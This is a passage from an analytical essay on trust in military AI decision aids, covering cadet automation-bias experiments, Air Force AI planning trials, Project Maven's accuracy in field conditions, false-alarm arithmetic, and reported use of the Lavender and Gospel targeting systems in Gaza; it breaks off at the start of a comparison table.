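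The number of real rejections depends on how often the first answers were right in the timed rounds, which the paper and its appendix do not report. The estimates below assume that no cadet abandoned a right answer after the AI confirmed it.

| First answers that were right | Trials where right advice agreed with the cadet | Trials where right advice contradicted the cadet | Contradictions the cadet rejected |
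|---|---|---|---|
| 77 per cent, as in practice | 199 | 59 | 30 (about half) |
| 60 per cent | 155 | 103 | 74 (about 72 per cent) |

Real rejections would thus make up about 6 per cent of all trials in the first case and 14 per cent in the second, rather than 44 per cent. Cadets may still have rejected many of the corrections they needed, but the published 44 per cent does not measure how many, and it cannot support the claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

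The aversion figure also cannot show that cadets and civilians were equally averse. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so the figure could hardly exceed 50 per cent for anyone. A person who ignored the AI would score about 50 per cent for aversion and zero for automation bias. Both groups seldom changed their answers, so both scored near that maximum. A fair comparison would use only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. The researchers could publish those counts from their existing data.

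### Were the cadets well calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians'. Their main evidence is that cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets.

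The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, about twice the rates in the text, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap. The direction is plausible, and asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit. But calibrated trust has to match actual reliability, and in this experiment the tested adviser was no more reliable than the untested one. Both were right half the time, no better than chance. The cadets could not discover this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. Their trust followed what the researchers told them about testing, which would be sensible in a real unit only if the testers' reports were sound.

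The cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were good at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, and so had less to lose by taking advice. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with perfect practice scores switched their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got every practice round wrong. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between cadets and civilians after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

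Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI first rose with people's background in the subject and then fell. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But switching is only a rough sign of automation bias, because some people were right to change their minds.

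The cadets knew much more about AI than the civilians did, which would put them past the peak. About 14 per cent answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the original study. The cadets were enthusiastic about AI's benefits but on balance doubted that it was more accurate than people, while the civilians on balance believed it was. Yet once Kahn and colleagues separated cadets from civilians, differences in AI background within the groups did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. Something else about West Point, or about the people it admits, may have protected the cadets.

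Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and both groups' exposure to AI has grown since then. A stronger test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias, then give all the cadets the same task. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that such training could be effective, but that the cadets' education is probably not typical of the military at present (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

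### Air Force planners against software

The US Air Force has tested AI on a harder kind of advice. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside the battle managers who would use them to direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The trials began in 2025, and a larger one called MASH combined several tools in May 2026.

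| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 (2025) | Matching aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH 3 (2025) | Planning a sequence of actions in battle | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute; 97 per cent viable for the best tool |
| MASH (May 2026) | Identifying targets, matching forces to them and planning | One task an hour, by one captain's account | Five or six tasks an hour |

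Accounts of the quality of the software's plans vary. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters the DASH 2 times in the table. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that the software had produced plans about 400 times faster than people, and reported Claude's warning that some of the plans would not work. The Air Force's press release was more positive. According to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the difference in tone between Claude's remarks and the release.

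Both accounts can be true. People make bad plans too, and a tool's plans can be as good as theirs on average but contain mistakes people would not make. Whether a commander notices those mistakes matters more than the average quality of the plans. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, which is more than any staff could read.

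Checking also removes much of the software's speed advantage. In DASH 2, people took a little over five minutes per plan and the software took less than a second. That makes the software about 400 times faster, but only if the commander accepts its plans unread. If an officer needs one minute to check each machine-made plan, and the human planners have checked theirs as they worked, the software is about five times faster, which is still useful.

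In DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the human ones. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false information that language models are prone to state confidently. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

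There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Ohlund compared the best tool with typical human performance, and the best of several tools usually owes some of its lead to luck. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not report how many plans the Air Force scored, who scored them or what made a plan viable. The human score is also surprisingly low for trained battle managers, perhaps because the problems were unfamiliar or the scoring was strict. Finally, the percentages do not measure whether a crew can recognise a viable plan, which matters because a commander carries out only one. A crew that writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, has an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one viable plan, but it must still choose the right one.

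The trial conditions probably also favoured the software. In DASH 2, developers watched crews work on the problems before designing tools to help with them, so the final demonstration closely resembled what the tools were built for. The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully include weather, and organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. In the first DASH trial, according to ExecutiveGov, crews worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Any practice they gained in the first scenario would have made the tools look better in the second. Having half of the crews start with the tools would remove that problem with almost no extra effort.

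### What the airmen said

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she was sceptical at first because battle planning is difficult and nuanced. She came to see some of the software's plans as "80% solutions", imperfect but good enough to build on, and said that this had increased her trust. Her trust seems to have grown along with her knowledge of the tool's limits, as calibrated trust should. The published results do not include how often she and her colleagues found the faulty 20 per cent.

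Other participants mostly praised the speed. Captain Adam Sochia gave the MASH figure of five or six tasks an hour, according to 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. After a further DASH trial, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force's research laboratory said that a well-designed tool could free up an operator's attention. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the laboratory collected data on workload but gives no figures. Freed attention helps against automation bias only if the operator uses it to check the tool's advice, and a busy headquarters may assign more tasks instead.

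Most of these comments reached the public through the Air Force's press officers, who had little reason to quote anyone still sceptical at the end. The comments are therefore good evidence that some airmen changed their minds, but not of how many did.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favoured giving AI narrow jobs at first. He explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can then still judge roughly what the answer should look like and second-guess the software. This approach gives up some of the benefit, since software is most useful on problems too large for people to work through. MASH instead linked target identification, weapon matching and planning, so an error at the start could affect everything after it. The next step may be AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks with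 less supervision. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with these agents.

### Tired commanders, testers and policymakers

The participants in these studies were not exhausted or afraid. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. The West Point cadets had only seconds to answer, but they earned the same small amount of course credit whether they were right or wrong. The crew of the Vincennes had more time, several minutes, but believed that an enemy fighter was approaching their ship. It is hard to say how such pressure would affect people's decisions. Fear of missing an attack might make them accept a machine's warning more readily, or it might make them cling to their own first impression, as some of the Vincennes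 crew did.

Commanders also learn about mistakes late, if at all, which can distort their trust even when they are trying to learn from experience. For *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), Parakh and Feigh had 26 video game players each command an aircraft carrier in a game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. The players divided five aircraft between the two jobs over several minutes and saw the final score only at the end. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, and they often blamed the wrong adviser. The players were civilians and the game was simple, but a headquarters that uses separate tools for finding targets, choosing weapons and making plans would have the same difficulty working out which one had failed.

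Hardly any comparable research covers testers or policymakers. A commentary in War on the Rocks predicts that lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers would define trust in terms of explainable software and human supervision. It argues that the resulting investments would do more to settle who takes the blame than to win wars. But the officers in Lushenko's research also wanted oversight and some human control, so the groups may differ less than the commentary suggests. To test this, researchers could give commanders, testers and congressional staff the same test report on a system, vary the time pressure and the consequences of error, and ask each person whether to approve the system.

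## Project Maven's trials and the drop in accuracy outside test conditions

Most of the officers and cadets in these experiments judged imaginary systems. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps have worked with a real one, Maven Smart System, since 2020, and kept using it even though they knew it was often wrong.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Project Maven develops computer vision software, which finds and labels objects in images. Soldiers see those labels alongside other intelligence on a platform called Maven Smart System. The labels can be inaccurate even when the platform is fast and convenient to use.

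### From sensor to strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The platform collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as tanks, and the platform draws a yellow box around each one on the user's screen.
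3. An analyst accepts or rejects the label, often after comparing it with other data on the same map.
4. The staff discard anything they may not lawfully strike and put the remaining targets in order of priority.
5. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles that could hit a chosen target. Users can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. A commander approves or refuses the strike. If a unit fires, analysts use new images to assess the damage.

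Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Most of the time saved comes from joining these steps, and later versions added language models to speed up the surrounding work.

The fifth step adds no evidence about whether the label from the second step is right. By the time a target reaches the commander, it has a priority, a matching weapon and a strike time, so it may look thoroughly examined even if only one analyst glanced at the original yellow box.

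### First uses in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven sent its first algorithms to US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. A week into combat trials, they were identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, writes that the users found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of the software's detections were still wrong. The two accounts may not conflict, since a detector can find 80 per cent of the vehicles in a video and still make more false detections than correct ones.

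A correct detection can also lead to a disputed strike. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. A tester would score the detection as correct because there was a vehicle, but it gave no evidence of who was inside.

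Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the increase does not show that the software was responsible.

### Scarlet Dragon

In 2020 General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". The corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank at the corps' base in North Carolina. Passing the target digitally to a Marine missile system took more than 12 hours (Republic World, *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*). By August 2024 the same job took under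 a minute, according to the corps' deputy commander (C4ISRNET).

Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one of the exercises. The corps worked with software companies in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. Each exercise began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Managers sometimes gave several companies the same task and compared the results. Company engineers sat beside soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently the corps could strike targets rather than by whether the software had reached its planned milestones.

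Many soldiers were sceptical at first, and one told Probasco that the system didn't work. With practice they learned when it worked. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and helped the developers improve it, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. In Lee and See's terms, the soldiers' trust had good resolution, because it followed changes in the system's performance. But they probably noticed false alarms, such as a yellow box around a haystack, more readily than missed targets, because everyone may overlook a tank that has no box around it.

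### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. Kahn and colleagues repeat the comparison, as does a 2026 report from CSET, the think tank that published Probasco's study.

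The comparison is strong evidence that Maven saves labour but weak evidence about errors. Probasco was studying how the Army developed the system and deliberately left out operational details. She does not report how many targets either cell handled or how often each was wrong. The Iraq cell also worked in a war against people who were trying to hide, while the corps worked in exercises whose organisers had set out the targets. Some of the saving must come from two decades of better satellites and networks, and the 20 soldiers had help from engineers who may not be included in the count.

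Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people did that, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people looked at each target, they would have 36 seconds each.

### Accuracy in snow and jungle

Bloomberg published the most widely quoted accuracy figures in 2024, and York (2024) repeated them in the Kyiv Independent. In 2026, Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, gave The Wire China further figures for earlier deployments.

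| Conditions | Who or what | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of imagery, reported in 2024 | Soldiers identifying tanks | 84% | York |
| The same | Maven | About 60% | York |
| Snow, reported in 2024 | Maven | 30% | York |
| The Philippines, after training on desert images | Maven | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | Maven | 10–30% | The Wire China |

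These figures describe past performance. Manson said that detection scores in Ukraine recovered after companies retrained their algorithms, but did not say by how much. A newer effort to recognise Chinese ships went well enough for the military to demonstrate it to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, although Manson had learned that its accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted.

More recent official figures mostly measure speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer vision, said that one unit had cut its targeting time from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports that the agency judged its year by how quickly its models ran, and that the delay had fallen by 80 per cent. NGA has also begun accrediting models against formal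 criteria and had approved two by 2025, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. People outside the military cannot determine Maven's current accuracy from these reports.

The older figures are hard to interpret too. "Correctly identifies a tank 60 per cent of the time" probably means that Maven recognised 60 per cent of the tanks it was shown. A commander deciding whether to strike needs to know Maven's precision, which is the share of the objects it labels as tanks that are tanks. The comparison with soldiers is also unusual. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

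### What changes between the test and the war

These drops are all examples of distribution shift. Training adjusts a model to pick up whatever separates tanks from everything else in the training images. In desert images, that might be a dark shape on pale ground with a sharp shadow and a trail of tracks. Snow can cover the hull and the tracks, and in the Philippines the background was mostly green.

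The objects also change. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) points out that analysts may only need to know that something is a tank, but targeting can require telling a Russian T-72 from a T-90. Armies modify their vehicles, so a model trained on fixed images soon goes out of date.

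Unlike weather, an enemy tries to fool the detector. Camouflage causes misses by making targets resemble their background, while decoys cause false alarms by making worthless objects resemble targets. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, finding an inflatable tank counted as a success, but in a war the same detection might have wasted a missile.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a system can pass a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They recommend testing in many more scenarios, but this quickly becomes expensive. Four kinds of weather, five terrains, four camera angles and three levels of camouflage make 240 combinations. With 100 images of each, testers would need 24,000 labelled images for a single type of vehicle. Even then, the enemy could repaint the vehicle so that it no longer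 matched those images.

### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

A model can fail without any warning in its output. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The model was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the test could not isolate the effect of the angle.

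The gap between 25 and 90 per cent can arise from the way a typical classifier calculates confidence. It gives each possible label a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the only labels are "missile" and "not a missile", and the first scores 2.2 points higher, the model's confidence in "missile" is 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or 90 per cent. This calculation compares the labels only with each other and does not measure how far the new image differs from the training images.

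Suppose nine out of ten long, thin shapes in the training images were missiles. The model may then give 90 per cent confidence for each such shape it detects. In images taken from directly overhead, pipes and lorry trailers may look much the same as missiles. The model still detects these shapes with 90 per cent confidence, even though only one in four may be a missile.

This matters to anyone who uses the confidence score as p in the threshold formula. With B = 1, C = 9 and no penalty for waiting, a commander who believes the 90 per cent score expects a strike to break even. If the true probability is 25 per cent, the expected loss is 6.5 (0.25 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5). Engineers can correct a model's confidence by checking it against labelled images from the new conditions, but an army is least likely to have those images at the start of a war.

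### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can also produce mostly false alarms while working as well as it did in testing. Suppose 2 per cent of the 10,000 objects in an area are targets. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else will produce 180 correct detections and 490 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
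| Targets | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other objects | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alerts are right, so p is about 27 per cent. Harmless objects are so common that the 5 per cent flagged by mistake outnumber the targets the detector finds. The detector's accuracy of 95 per cent is again misleading, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate.

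In general, if b is the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), d the share of targets the detector finds and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

p = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

If snow cuts d from 90 to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, p falls to 11 per cent. To raise p to 90 per cent in the original example, engineers would have to reduce f from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

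Changing where a detector is used can matter as much as changing its software. If 20 per cent of the objects are targets, as might be true near an armoured column, the same detector has a p of 82 per cent. The military appears to reason this way about a war in the Pacific. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, Manson says people expect to accept more risk from algorithms at sea than on land, especially in cities. The argument she heard was that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so almost everything left would be hostile.

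If 80 per cent of the ships were hostile, p would be about 99 per cent. With fewer civilians nearby, a typical error would also do less harm. But the calculation holds only if merchant captains received the warning and were able to leave. It also counts a force's own ships among the other 20 per cent, and a mistake involving one of them would be very serious.

### Why commanders kept using it

In 2024 the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. That is a reasonable grade for a system used to show analysts where to look. In the example above, an analyst who examines only the alerts has 670 objects to check instead of 10,000. If the analyst keeps 90 per cent of the real targets and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones, 162 targets and 49 other objects remain, and p rises from 27 to 77 per cent.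 A second check of the same quality would raise p to 97 per cent, provided the two analysts do not make the same mistakes, as they might well do with a good decoy.

Speed is the other reason. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts. If people can examine only a tenth of the images and recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in them, they will find about 8 per cent of all the tanks, assuming the tanks are spread evenly. Software that recognises 30 per cent but examines every image will find more than three times as many. Analysts do better than this in practice because they choose where to look, but they can't choose well in places they have never examined.

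This approach proved useful in the war in Ukraine. Soldiers from the corps went to Europe in 2022 and found that the algorithms performed badly. Manson says that companies retrained them overnight on images of the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", which it avoided calling targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267, according to Kraus. The users knew about the early failures and could call engineers and compare the algorithms' output with other intelligence.

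Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, thinks the military is still too cautious. She argues that computer vision is mature and that institutions hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. Analysts keep searching images by hand while rivals such as China automate the work. The 2024 figures give her some support, since soldiers failed to identify about one tank in six and nobody proposed taking them off the task. But Pierson also accepts that targeting needs finer labels and constant retraining, and complains that the Pentagon's approval process keeps models from being updated when they should be. Her case is therefore stronger for using AI to find objects for analysts to examine than for using it to decide what to strike.

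### When human checking stops working

The case for using an imperfect detector depends on people rejecting its errors. One officer described approving an algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right every time. But if an analyst passes every real target and rejects only 10 per cent of the false alarms, the human check raises p, the share of detections that are real targets, only from 27 to 29 per cent in the example.

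More accurate software may make operators more prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The soldiers at Scarlet Dragon checked Maven partly because they had seen it fail, and new users will have seen fewer failures. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, a U.S. Army article, reports that Army instructors were developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators in 2026 because units were receiving the system so quickly. Eight hours is hardly enough to learn how the detector performs in bad weather, though it is enough to learn the controls.

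Maven's errors can also surprise experienced users. A soldier who knows how the system fails in Ukrainian snow may not know how it fails in a Pacific port, and each retraining may remove familiar errors and introduce new ones.

Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The military used Maven in the 2026 Iran war and maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the steps before that decision now move so fast that people are losing the ability to verify them. A commander may still make every final decision without having time to check any of them.

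A headquarters could test whether its checks still work by mixing known false alarms with the real alerts during exercises and measuring what share the analysts reject. If that share falls as the pace rises, the commander would know how many targets a day the staff can handle before their approval becomes unreliable.

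## Lavender in Gaza: the dispute over an accepted error rate

Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Israeli officers who spoke anonymously said the army approved a system called Lavender for mass use in Gaza after finding that about one in ten of the people it marked were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denies using AI in this way.

The war began after militants led by Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. By September 2026, Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinians killed in Israel's campaign, according to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). The count does not separate civilians from fighters.

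### A score for each person

Abraham (2024) first described the system publicly in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers gave the program data on known members, and it searched the population for people with similar characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score.

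In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) call the method positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers start with some confirmed militants and a much larger group of people of unknown status. The program learns to tell the two groups apart, even though the larger one contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians. The score therefore measures how closely a person resembles the militants the army already knew about.

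A score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. To convert scores into probabilities, engineers would need to know what share of all militants they had already identified, and whether those militants were typical of the rest. The identified militants probably were not typical, which would be another case of distribution shift. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior.

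Someone also had to choose the score above which a person became a potential target. In a 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine obtained on video, the head of the army's data science and AI centre said of a system of this kind, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

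### Gospel and the buildings

Lavender proposed people as targets, while a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other sites. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Gospel's algorithms search satellite images, intercepted messages and other data for signs of tunnels, rockets and similar targets. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

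The two systems fail in different ways. An analyst who doubts that a building hides a tunnel can look for the entrance in another photograph. Membership of an organisation is harder to check, and people can reasonably disagree about who counts as a member. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas in various ways but receives no salary from it is an operative, and whether someone who left years ago still is.

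If Lavender marked the wrong person, the resulting attack could also destroy a building. Officers fed names from Lavender into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked person entered his family home. The army often attacked the home because he was easiest to find there.

### The sample check

At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, +972 Magazine's sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

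B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, long enough to hear whether the voice on the phone was a man's. The army assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check did not protect a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill, but two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

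### What 10 per cent of 37,000 means

At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people. This figure can't show how many people the army killed by mistake, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. There is also some uncertainty in the estimate because the error rate comes from a sample of several hundred. If the sample contained 300 people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked.

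The staff sampled only people Lavender had selected, so their 90 per cent is an estimate of precision, the share of selected people who were correctly marked. A system with high precision can still make thousands of errors. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so wrongly marking only one civilian in about 600 would produce 3,700 false marks.

The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification. B. described the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Membership in that wing is a narrower test than affiliation with Hamas, and by that test the error rate could have been well above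 10 per cent.

Other errors could arise after Lavender had correctly identified a militant. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the army then bombed that man at home. Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not necessarily reveal who was carrying his phone.

A precision of 90 per cent applies only to the cut-off at which staff measured it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what can happen when an army lowers the cut-off to get more targets.

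| People marked | Number | Precision | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original cut-off | 20,000 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Added by lowering the cut-off | 17,000 | 60% | 6,800 |
| Total | 37,000 | 76% | 8,800 |

An officer who still assumed the original 90 per cent accuracy would expect 3,700 errors instead of 8,800. Even the new average of 76 per cent is too high for this decision, because the people added have only a 60 per cent chance of being militants. If nothing is lost by waiting, the acceptance-threshold formula justifies striking at 60 per cent only if a wrong strike is at most 1.5 times as bad as a right strike is good. At 90 per cent, the limit is nine times. Unless the army drew a new sample after every change, it could not know which of these limits applied to its strikes.

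### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejected the central claims in a statement, which the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to verify each target independently, and commanders assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. It also said it did not use AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist.

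That last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which an army commander described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The rest of the statement is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing how colleagues had used it under pressure. It also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Calling Lavender a database settles little, because a database that ranks people for an analyst is still a decision-support system.

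Elliott doubts that careful legal review was possible at the pace of the first days. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in 100 hours. Elliott generously assumes that ten lawyers were on duty, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, and that Elliott had been too trusting of anonymous sources. Elliott's calculation also covers only the first four days of the bombing, more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, so it shows how rushed the army was but cannot confirm the 20-second reviews.

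### Disagreement inside Israeli intelligence

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation published in December 2024, gave a second account. It drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, three of whom confirmed that Lavender scored people.

Another dispute reportedly began years before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, believed that people were a "bottleneck" in finding targets and that machine learning would remove it. His unit reorganised around engineers and cut Arabic specialists. Some officers thought it was sacrificing quality for speed. An internal audit found that some language software misinterpreted Arabic slang, and two people said one program was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb,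 and the software could not distinguish this use from references to the fruit.

An analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former official said. Without that information, even a sceptical commander cannot calibrate his trust in the algorithm.

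Supporters of the technology, including Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that finding and destroying enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The military told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made its process more accurate. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, thought the tools had transformed the pace of that process but not its quality.

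| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | The Israeli military | The Washington Post's sources |
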